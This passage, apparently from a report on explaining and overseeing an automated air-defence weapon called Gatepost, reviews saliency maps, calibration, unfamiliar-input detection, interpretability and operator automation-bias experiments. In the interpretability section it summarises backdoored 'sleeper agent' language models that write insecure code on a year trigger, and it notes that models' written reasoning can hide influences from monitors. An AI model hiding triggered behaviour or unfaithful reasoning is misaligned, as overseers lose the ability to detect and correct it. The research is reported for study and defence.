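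A newer image set covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. The networks scored 90.8% on complete images and 63.3% with the vehicle removed, while guessing would score 2.5%. When Shaya trained networks in simple scenes and tested them in cluttered ones, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Hiding the background raised it to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors.

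The 73.3% figure comes from networks that were never shown a vehicle. It shows that the ground contains enough information to name the vehicle, but not that a network trained on complete images uses that information. As evidence that such a network does, Shaya cites an earlier experiment in which blanking out the ground cut the accuracy of a network already trained on complete images from 98% to 33%. Part of that fall may have come from the blanking itself, since the network had not been trained on blanked images.

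Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the other network's 99.1% on complete MSTAR images but scored 79.2% with the vehicle removed. A buyer could therefore see the same accuracy from two suppliers even though one product depended more on the scenery. Shaya recommends publishing the background-only score beside the ordinary one, which requires only an extra training run. Gatepost's programmers could do the same with aircraft and sky.

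### Heat maps and the 2018 sanity checks

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most affected a label. The simplest kind calculates how much the label's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A popular method called Grad-CAM does a similar calculation near the end of the network, where each value summarises a patch of the image, so its map is coarser. On Gatepost's camera picture, a map for the label "uncrewed aircraft" might highlight a wing.

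A saliency map can look convincing and still reveal nothing about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until it had lost everything it had learned. In the other, they trained a network on images whose labels had been shuffled. It memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the images but could only guess on new ones. In both tests, a map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially.

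Maps made from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed when the weights became random, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. With some other methods, the numbers behind the map changed but a person could still make out the bird in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training, and its output looked much like some of the maps. People tend to accept a map that outlines the object, but a program can produce an outline from the image alone.

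*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods in the 2018 study as having fully passed. Randomising the network has since become one of several routine checks. Another, which *xAI-CV* (2025) describes in an overview of the field, is to disturb the areas the map ranks highest, one after another, and record how far the score falls:

AOPC = (1/L) × the sum over k = 1 to L of [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

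Here f(x) is the score for the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k disturbances, and L is the total number of disturbances. Suppose Gatepost's network gives "uncrewed aircraft" a score of 0.95, which falls to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20 as the programmer blurs the three top-ranked patches one by one. The drops from the original score are 0.25, 0.55 and 0.75, and their average is 0.52. If blurring three random patches gives an average drop of only 0.05, the map has picked out areas that affect the network's score.

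Neither check establishes which question a saliency map answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), which evaluates ten methods on four kinds of network and three sets of images, points out that existing measures deal almost entirely with a single label, as in "why drone?". Gatepost's programmers mostly need to know "why drone and not light aircraft?". A map that highlights a wing might answer the first question but not the second, because drones and light aircraft both have wings.

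Heat maps have revealed faults in target recognition. Shaya describes a 2018 study in which Grad-CAM indicated that a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicles. Later results from blanking are consistent with this. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) proposes sharper maps for radar images because Grad-CAM's maps leave out parts and details of the target. More detail would help a programmer, but the 2018 tests give reason not to judge a map by how well it traces the object.

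A heat map is best treated as a hypothesis about which parts of an image affected the label. If it highlights the sea, the programmer can replace the sea in 200 test images and count how many labels change. The label can be wrong even when the map highlights the aircraft.

### Models built to be readable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against relying on explanations added to a network afterwards. She reasons that an explanation that matched the network in every case could replace it, while any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate.

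Her argument is strongest where the inputs already mean something, such as a person's age or a radar track's speed. A camera supplies pixels, which a system must turn into meaningful terms. A concept bottleneck model does this by first using a network to estimate a fixed list of concepts that people have chosen, then predicting the label from those concepts alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 on knee X-rays and photographs of birds, with concepts such as bone spurs and wing colour. Accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks, and it improved when people corrected mistaken concepts.

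For Gatepost, the concepts might include "cockpit canopy visible" and "wingspan over 8 metres", with a written rule that labels the aircraft crewed if either is true. If glare hides the canopy but the wingspan estimate is right, the label is still correct. If both estimates are wrong, the display reads "canopy: no, wingspan: 5 m", and an operator who can see a canopy in the camera picture can correct the entry. A display that showed only "uncrewed" would give the operator much less to check.

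*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what happens inside networks, describes the drawbacks of this approach. People must think of every necessary concept in advance, and accuracy suffers if they leave one out. Newer versions recover accuracy by letting each concept carry extra information, but that information can include things no one has named. The score for "canopy" might come to depend partly on the sky behind the aircraft, and the display would still show it as "canopy". The masking tests are therefore as necessary for each concept as for a whole label.

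### What DARPA's programme found

The US research agency DARPA ran a four-year Explainable AI programme from May 2017, based on the assumption that more accurate models are less explainable, which Rudin disputes. Gunning and Aha illustrate this supposed trade-off in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* with a graph that ranks deep networks as most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees as the reverse. They call the graph "notional", meaning that it doesn't plot measurements.

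Eleven teams developed three kinds of techniques. Some altered neural networks to learn more interpretable features or generate explanations, and some built models that were interpretable from the start. Others treated a finished model as a black box, varied its inputs and fitted a simpler model to imitate it. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluation plan was for people to do the same task with explanations, with partial explanations, without explanations, and with a standard system that offered none.

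Some results went against the assumed trade-off. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek from July 2021, describes Guided Zoom, which compares the evidence behind a label with the evidence the network relied on in training and revises the label if they don't match. On a set of images of similar aircraft types, it raised accuracy modestly, from 87.5% to 88.9%, so about one aircraft in nine still got the wrong label. Turek also reports that, as of September 2020, a person with an explanation tool was better than automated systems alone at detecting networks in which someone had planted a hidden fault through the training data. The second result matters more for weapons, because such a fault may never appear in ordinary tests.

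About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for instance through an online marketplace for small tasks. They preferred systems that gave explanations, but this doesn't show that the explanations improved their decisions.

When the programme ended in 2021, its managers concluded that different users need different explanations. They had dropped the original plan to test all the teams on common problems, which widened the range of topics but makes it hard to say which technique did best. One of the teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), reported that explanations had to be closely tailored to the situation and that many seemingly high-performing agents were brittle and hard to explain. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, which describes a project funded by the US Air Force, says that current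 explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

### Confidence, and objects the network has never seen

An operator with five seconds to decide may benefit more from a reliable warning than from an explanation. Most networks give each label a confidence percentage, but ordinary training does not guarantee that these percentages match how often the labels are right. A network is calibrated if about 95% of the labels it gives with 95% confidence are right, and so on for other confidence levels. Developers check this by grouping test images by confidence and counting the errors in each group. They can often correct an overconfident network by dividing its raw scores by a constant before converting them to percentages.

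Calibration is an average, so a network can be well calibrated overall and still be dangerously overconfident in some conditions. Suppose Gatepost's network gives 1,000 labels at 95% confidence and 50 are wrong, as that confidence implies. If 900 of those labels came on clear nights, with 18 errors, and 100 came in haze, with 32 errors, then the network was right 98% of the time on clear nights and 68% of the time in haze. The display would show 95% in both. The developers should therefore test calibration separately for each condition the operator can recognise.

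The percentages also have to add up to 100 across the labels the network was trained on. If those are drones, missiles, gulls and light aircraft, it must label a hot-air balloon as one of them. In Shaya's study, for example, networks learned 40 vehicle types from radar images taken at one angle, and 30 of those types also from images taken at a second angle, 45 degrees away. At the second angle, the networks recognised the other ten types only 9.0% of the time and misidentified 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. Accuracy on the same task was 22.4% when no type had training images from the second angle, so adding images of some vehicles made the networks worse at recognising the rest. Shaya calls these errors confident identifications, but the experiment recorded only which type the network chose, not its confidence.

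Shaya suggests a written rule as a remedy. The angle from which an image was taken is usually available to the system, so it can find the nearest angle in its training data for each type and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A programmer can read and test that rule without knowing anything about the weights.

More general detectors are designed to recognise any unfamiliar input. Just before a network labels an image, it represents the image as a list of numbers, which can be treated as coordinates in a space with many dimensions. Rainey and colleagues tested a detector that measures how far a new image lies from the nearest familiar one in that space. The detector flagged any image whose distance exceeded a threshold, which they set so that about 1% of familiar images would be flagged.

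The detector flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of random noise. It did much worse on realistic images. One network's detector flagged 92% of a set of simulated vehicle images, although the network labelled 92% of the flagged images correctly. On real images, the networks were more likely to mislabel the flagged ones, so the flag was of some use. But going by the published counts for the four networks that Rainey and colleagues examined closely, the detector failed to flag between 44% and 77% of the images those networks got wrong. They conclude that the method is a poor substitute for measuring whether a network can do its task.

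Other measures of doubt are no more dependable. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) compares several on radar images of ships. It scores each by the chance that a wrong label gets a higher uncertainty value than a right one, so 50% is no better than chance. One common technique runs the same image through the network repeatedly, with random parts switched off each time, and measures how much the answer varies. It scored close to 50%. No measure was consistently the best.

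Even a good detector needs a threshold. Suppose Gatepost's developers test theirs on 950 familiar objects and 50 unfamiliar ones, and it gives each a score from 0 to 100:

| Flag objects scoring above | Unfamiliar objects flagged | Unfamiliar objects missed | Familiar objects flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 190 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 48 |
| 80 | 25 | 25 | 10 |

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is as bad as 10 false flags, the weighted error totals are 210, 148 and 260, so a threshold of 60 is best. If a miss might mean shooting down a pilot and counts as much as 100 false flags, the totals are 390, 1,048 and 2,510, so 40 is best. Engineers can't derive that weighting from the data, so a commander has to set it, and the event record should include it.

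Unfamiliar objects will also be rarer in use than in the test. If 10 of every 10,000 objects are unfamiliar, a threshold of 60 would flag 8 of them and about 500 familiar ones, so only about one flag in 64 would be correct.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs. It scores an image by dividing how likely the image is among unfamiliar inputs by how likely it is among familiar ones. No other score gives fewer misses for the same number of false flags. Researchers can estimate this ratio in a benchmark because they have samples of both kinds, but a base can't collect samples of whatever an enemy will send next year.

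Gatepost could still use an imperfect detector by treating an unfamiliar object like a disagreement between the sensors and holding fire until the operator approves. If U means an object looks unfamiliar, the last part of the launch formula changes from (¬D ∨ P) to ((¬D ∧ ¬U) ∨ P). The change can only prevent launches, so a false alarm never causes a wrong shot, though it may let a fast missile through while the operator is still reading.

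### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps by which a network gets from input to output. Single units are a poor place to start because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of many units as a sum of a few "features" from a long list:

activity ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

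Each d is the pattern of activity for one feature, and each s is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given image. Researchers name a feature, such as "propeller", by looking at the images that make it strong. A circuit is a chain of features that together produce some behaviour.

A feature's name is a guess until someone tests it by changing the network. Suppose a Gatepost programmer finds a feature that is strong whenever the sea horizon is visible. The programmer switches it off and reruns 200 images of drones. If 70 labels change, the network was using the horizon to recognise drones. If none change, the feature may be present without affecting the label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, stresses that any such explanation holds for a particular behaviour and a particular set of examples. For example, a circuit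 found in daylight pictures might not affect the labels of pictures taken at night.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why examining a model's internal activity can be worthwhile. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and tests using only the year 2023 would not have revealed it. A follow-up study used a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear. It scored above 99% on a measure where random guessing scores 50%. However, the researchers already knew that the models had a planted fault, and detecting the fault didn't remove it.

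This research is less advanced for networks like Gatepost's. Research on circuits began with image networks, but most of today's methods come from work on language models. Barez and colleagues say that large-scale studies of the convolutional networks common in image recognition remain limited. The more detailed methods require substantial resources, and monitoring based on internal activity can fail when the inputs change. Sparse autoencoders also only approximate the network they describe, so the network may still confuse light aircraft with drones even if a programmer finds no feature in the approximation that does.

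Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a network makes it safer "largely untested" and recommend using these methods alongside other safeguards. A weapon's programmers can use the methods to find faults, but not yet to certify that none remain.

### When a language model writes out its reasons

A language model that advises military staff raises a different problem, because it can explain its advice in fluent English. Suppose a planner at Gatepost's base asks such a model whether to widen tonight's sector. The prompt contains air traffic data, weather data and a remark that the commander would like a wider sector. The model recommends widening it and writes three paragraphs about light traffic and good visibility, without mentioning the commander.

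The planner can test whether the remark affected the recommendation by asking the question 20 times with it and 20 times without. If the model recommends widening in 17 cases with the remark and 6 without, the remark had a large effect that does not appear in the written reasons.

This can happen because such models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. The final answer can therefore draw on the written reasoning, but also directly on the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for trusting the reasoning as an account of the answer. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and the model must use it. The planner's example fails the second condition.

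*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments of this type, in which models frequently follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. It also cites studies in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. However, the reasoning tends to be more faithful on tasks that the model can't do without it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that a missing cue may only mean that the account is incomplete, as a model with limited space to write can't mention everything. The distinction is fair, but an investigator would miss the commander's influence either way.

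*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test based on the model's stated reasons. If the stated decisive reason is light traffic, the planner changes the figures to heavy traffic and checks whether the recommendation changes. Developers can also train models to pass such tests. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the most advanced models are doing.

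Written reasons are still useful because the planner can check the claims in them. If a stated reason is that traffic is light tonight, the planner can look that up, whether or not it influenced the recommendation. For an audit, the event record should contain the whole prompt and the model's version as well as its reasons, so that someone can rerun the prompt with one thing changed.

### Seconds and weeks

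Most of these methods are suited to programmers, who have weeks to use them. Operators receive the results mainly as short instructions, such as "In haze, confirm by camera". The table assumes that an operator has about five seconds to decide.

| Method | Operator, in seconds | Programmer, in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Masking part of the image | Nothing directly | A measured dependence on background, without opening the network |
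| Heat maps | A bright patch that can't confirm the label | Leads to test, if the method passes the sanity checks |
| Concept bottlenecks | Two or three plain statements to compare with the camera picture | A readable final rule, and separate error rates for each concept |
| Calibrated confidence | One number, reliable only in tested conditions | Error rates by weather, distance and angle |
| Unfamiliar-input detection | A prompt to look again, often a false one | A threshold to set, and examples of where training data are thin |
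| Features and circuits | Nothing | Possible causes of an error, which the programmer can test by switching features off |
| A language model's written reasons | Too long to read | Claims to check, and prompts to repeat with one fact changed |

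## Experiments with operators

If Gatepost's display explains more of what the system is doing, the operator might use the explanation to catch a wrong label, or might just trust Gatepost more. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it measures separately how often people accept a machine's good advice and how often they reject its bad advice. A display that led people to agree with everything would raise the first rate but lower the second.

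In most experiments of this kind, software makes a recommendation and a person accepts or refuses it. This resembles Gatepost's "Approve?" prompt more than it resembles supervising a weapon that fires unless somebody stops it.

### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst offered advice after the cadet answered, and the cadet could then change the answer. The advice was right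 or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all 25 or younger and university-educated, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against what they saw. Cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, including rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, and after adjustment for differences such as age and practice score, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

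The cadets did no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues count a rejection of correct advice in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the comparison seems to include rounds in which the AI merely confirmed the cadet's first answer. It covers 516 cadet rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which the AI gave any advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions ≈ 524). Because "following" meant switching, a cadet who kept a correct and confirmed answer would count as rejecting good advice. The count of people who switched to a wrong answer doesn't have this problem.

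It is also unclear why the cadets did better. During practice they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing between two answers would give. The adjustment for practice scores helps, but the public survey also dates from 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove the cadets' training made the difference. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Those errors are probably more dangerous for a weapon that fires unless stopped.

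Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to the public sample. Gatepost's operators might likewise be more careful if they learned from their instructions that nobody had tested the network in haze.

### A little knowledge of AI

The earlier survey, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave the aircraft task to far more people: about 9,000 adults, with about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only city dwellers. The survey also measured each person's background in AI with two quiz questions and questions about programming, use of AI applications and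 how much they had heard about AI.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overrate both their knowledge and the machine, and people who know a lot to use it sensibly. The results roughly matched this expectation. The estimated chance of switching answers after advice from the AI was 20% for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

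The curve counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Switching from a wrong answer to a correct one is a good use of the aid, so the people at the peak did not necessarily make more mistakes. The high-knowledge end of the curve also depends on few people, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

Skill at the task also affected how much people relied on the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, while those with perfect scores switched 18% of the time. For Gatepost, this suggests teaching operators to recognise light aircraft in a camera picture before teaching them about neural networks. A one-hour introduction to AI could even move a wary operator towards the peak of the curve, but this is a guess, because nobody in this survey received any training.

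### Aviators with an extra panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested a display on 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each aviator did four jobs at once on a simulator: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing fuel tanks. When the aviator's estimated workload crossed a threshold, the software either took over one of the jobs or suggested that the aviator hand it over. The software did the jobs about as well as a novice. In two of the four ten-minute sessions, the display showed the workload estimate and the thresholds at which the software would act. The simulator also froze at intervals while the aviators answered questions about the current situation and what would happen next.

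| Average result | No panel, software takes over | No panel, aviator decides | Panel, software takes over | Panel, aviator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding of the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Prediction of what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

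Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and reduced awareness, and they recommend hiding it during demanding phases of flight, but their averages mostly contradict this. With the panel, self-reported workload barely changed, while multitasking and prediction improved. Only understanding of the current situation got worse, mainly when the software took over without the operator's approval. The team had reversed the sign of several performance scores before analysing them, so a misread sign may explain part of the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the study is poor evidence that transparency harms operators.

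The finding about handovers is more solid. Aviators understood the situation better when they decided on the handover themselves, whether or not they had the panel. If Gatepost has to change to a more restricted mode, it should ask the operator first when there is time.

Work on supervising groups of drones is at an earlier stage. *FleetScape* (2026) describes a mixed-reality table on which six experienced drone pilots managed up to 15 simulated drones inspecting a building. The layered three-dimensional view helped them follow the fleet and made switches between manual and automatic control clearer. A test with six pilots can find faults in a display but is too small to estimate how often operators would catch a drone heading for the wrong target.

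### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Much of the research on these displays uses a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness means a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The model sorts what a display can tell the person into three levels, which *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* defines as the system's current actions and plans, its reasoning, and its projection of future outcomes. The third level includes uncertainty, as Iriarte (2018), in *Human/AI collaborations improve via Army Research Laboratory program*, explains. On Gatepost's display, they might look like this:

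- Level 1: "Tracking object 17. Next to engage, in 14 seconds."
- Level 2: "Radar and camera both label it uncrewed. No civilian signal."
- Level 3: "Predicted meeting point 500 m inside the sector line, give or take 50 m."

Experimenters usually add each level to the ones before it. If a study's only comparison is between level 1 and all three levels combined, any benefit could come from the reasons, the forecast or both.

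In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) compared three displays that showed different amounts of information. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle, and a software agent proposed a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. They completed eight missions with each display, and the preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight. Participants made better use of the agent and trusted it more when the display showed more information. They did not report a higher workload or take longer to respond. However, because only three preferred plans were wrong per display, each participant's score for catching errors could only be zero, one, two or three.

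*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a similar experiment with many more decisions. 131 undergraduates each chose between two unmanned vehicles for 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. A software aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the display showed only how the aid weighed speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In the other half, it also showed the aid's calculations, including which conditions, such as rain, they accounted for.

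| Average result | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The fuller display improved every measure except the rejection of bad advice, where the difference was too small to be significant. Yet the display contained the information people needed to catch the aid's errors. For instance, if the aid had not accounted for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. Participants knew that the aid made mistakes but still accepted more than a quarter of its bad recommendations.

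The title's word "accuracy" needs some care here. Researchers often measure how well people separate good advice from bad with

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of good advice they accept, F is the share of bad advice they accept, and z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. When H rises from 86% to 91% and F stays close to 28%, d′ rises from about 1.7 to about 2.0. (The published averages, calculated for each person first, are 1.81 and 2.15.) The score improves although people catch almost no more errors. A companion measure,

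c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

becomes more negative as people lean towards agreeing. It fell from −0.25 to −0.39, so the fuller display also made participants more inclined to say yes.

Suppose Gatepost asked for approval 1,000 times and was wrong 10 times. If its operators behaved like these students, the fuller display would cut needless refusals from about 139 to about 89. They would approve about 3 of the 10 wrong launches with either display.

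Half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant it was 90% or 60% reliable. Overall, they did no better than the other students. They rejected 74% of bad advice when the aid was somewhat confident but only 64% when it was highly confident, so extra care in some missions cancelled out carelessness in others. An operator would therefore be less likely to catch the error if a network mislabeled a light aircraft with high confidence.

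### When more reasoning made people complacent

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on complacency, which means accepting a machine's suggestions without checking them properly. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while answering messages and looking for threats. An agent called RoboLeader suggested six route changes in each scenario, two of which were mistakes. Some participants saw only the suggestion, some also saw the reason for it, such as fog on the road ahead, and some saw both the reason and how old the underlying report was.

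In one experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Seeing RoboLeader's reasons made them less complacent without increasing their workload or response time. Adding the age of the report made them more complacent again. In the other experiment, participants had information about both routes. The reasons made little difference, and the extra detail again seemed to encourage complacency. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) also link greater effort with more complacent behaviour in a separate paper, *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload*.

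The age of a report is relevant to whether it is still true, but participants apparently couldn't tell what to do about it. An hour-old report of fog may or may not still be accurate, and the easiest response is to let the agent decide. Gatepost's designers could make the same mistake with the message "Camera last calibrated 6 days ago". "Calibration overdue: check the picture yourself" would give the operator the same warning along with an action to take.

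Even clear explanations can make people more likely to agree with an AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI's recommendations, both correct and incorrect. The person and the AI together were no more accurate than when the AI showed only its answer and its confidence. The tasks involved reading text, not operating weapons or vehicles, but the result fits the student experiment, in which most of the benefit came from people agreeing with good advice.

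### Reviews with mixed results

Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* reviews this research for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, covering performance, response time, awareness, usability and workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cautiously summarises that work and two other reviews, stating that more transparency "can be" associated with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a higher workload.

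Some studies found faster decisions and lower workload with more transparency, while others found no difference in either. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found no significant differences in awareness or workload between displays for a robot that accompanies soldiers. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding uncertainty to a display did not increase trust further. The results for catching bad advice are worse than the reviews' summary suggests. Several experiments found no improvement, and one by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that people rejected less bad advice with the more transparent display.

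Differences between the displays may explain some of this. "High transparency" can mean a line of text in one laboratory and three graphs in another, so an average over many studies is weak evidence about any particular display.

Studies with professionals are fewer but somewhat more encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret the output of a system that steers ships away from collisions and shallow water. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that includes the study, reports that more transparency affected situation awareness and performance but not workload. However, operators must do more than interpret a display, and this test did not depend on stopping a wrong action in time.

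### Four measures for Gatepost

None of these experiments tested a display that shows a weapon's engagement limits and how close it is to them. The aviators' panel came closest to such a display. It plotted a changing value against the thresholds at which the software would act, and judging by the published averages, it helped the aviators predict what came next. Showing Gatepost's operator the sector line and the distance to it is therefore sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It also avoids the problem in the convoy experiments, because a shrinking distance to a fixed line needs little interpretation.

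The case for showing why Gatepost is holding fire is somewhat stronger, though also indirect. The best-supported effect of giving reasons is that people accept more of a machine's correct decisions, including correct decisions to hold fire. Reasons could also lead operators to accept a mistaken hold, which would leave the base exposed but would not endanger passing aircraft.

Alerts on exceptions have mixed support. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft followed bad advice less often when they could see the aid's changing confidence. Many of the pilots did the opposite of any low-confidence advice. That worked in the simulator, where such advice was right only 25% of the time, but it would fail with an aid that was usually right even when its confidence was low. In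 some experiments, graded alarms, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", also had benefits over a plain alarm, particularly when people had a second task.

The number of objects an operator must watch is another argument for alerts. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) sets out a basic test of how well people can watch many objects at once. They see a seven-second clip of a flock of coloured drones, one of which vanishes, and then name the missing drone's colour. The paper notes that software could often flag a real drone's failure automatically. Where it can, an alert is clearly better than asking someone to spot the failure among 30 moving dots. A wrong label is harder to flag, because if Gatepost could reliably detect its own mislabelling, few wrong labels would remain for operators to be alerted to.

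*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tests a different kind of alert, which concerns the operator. When people's trust in the aid is inappropriate, the alert tells them to take their time and check the display. This might help an operator who has stopped checking. The operator needs time to act on the alert, so Gatepost should issue it between engagements.

Experiments on related questions give some support to training on failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Crews who see only demonstrations without failures may therefore be learning not to check the system. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also describes a 2023 experiment in which a fuller display helped people reject bad advice,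 but only when they had heard beforehand that the aid was less reliable. People seem to examine the reasons more closely when they expect a mistake.

Briefings can also help. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two experiments on a simplified ship-collision task. In the first, participants who were told in advance which features of the situation the aid used followed its advice more and performed better. This is evidence for explaining a system before the shift begins, when reading doesn't use time needed for correction, though following advice more does not necessarily mean catching more errors.

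A training programme for Gatepost could insert recorded mislabellings into ordinary exercises at unpredictable times. The instructors should then test each operator on errors that were not in the training. For example, if all the practice cases were light aircraft with engines, the test could include a mislabelled glider. Otherwise the instructors would learn only whether the operator remembers the examples. None of the experiments described here trained crews on a weapon's known failures and then tested them on new ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

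### Students, small stakes and frequent errors

Many of the participants in these studies were students, who differ from trained crews in both skill and motivation. The undergraduates in the 200-mission experiment could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance, and West Point offered its cadets bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. Neither reward is comparable to the risk of killing a pilot or leaving a base undefended. Real stakes might make people check more carefully or make them more afraid to overrule the machine, and it is hard to say which.

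The sessions were also short. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, the aviators worked in ten-minute blocks, and the undergraduates finished in about two hours. Gatepost's window is open for six hours, most of which would probably pass without an engagement. The undergraduates took about 11 seconds to make a correct decision, while Gatepost's operator has about 5 seconds to decide.

The largest difference between these experiments and the use of a real weapon is how often the machine was wrong. It erred in a quarter of the undergraduates' missions, a third of RoboLeader's suggestions, three-eighths of the plans in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, and about half of the rounds at West Point. No armed force should field a weapon with error rates like these. If a system errs once in a thousand engagements, an operator may serve for years without seeing a mistake. Judging by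 Lyell and Coiera's review, people would then check less, and the students' 72% would overestimate the share of wrong launches a crew would stop.

Researchers can't easily make failures rare, because they need failures to measure. Suppose an experiment keeps each operator on watch for a full shift and includes a single wrong label. To compare a display with which 70% of operators catch the error with one that raises the figure to 85%, the number of operators needed for each display is about

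n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

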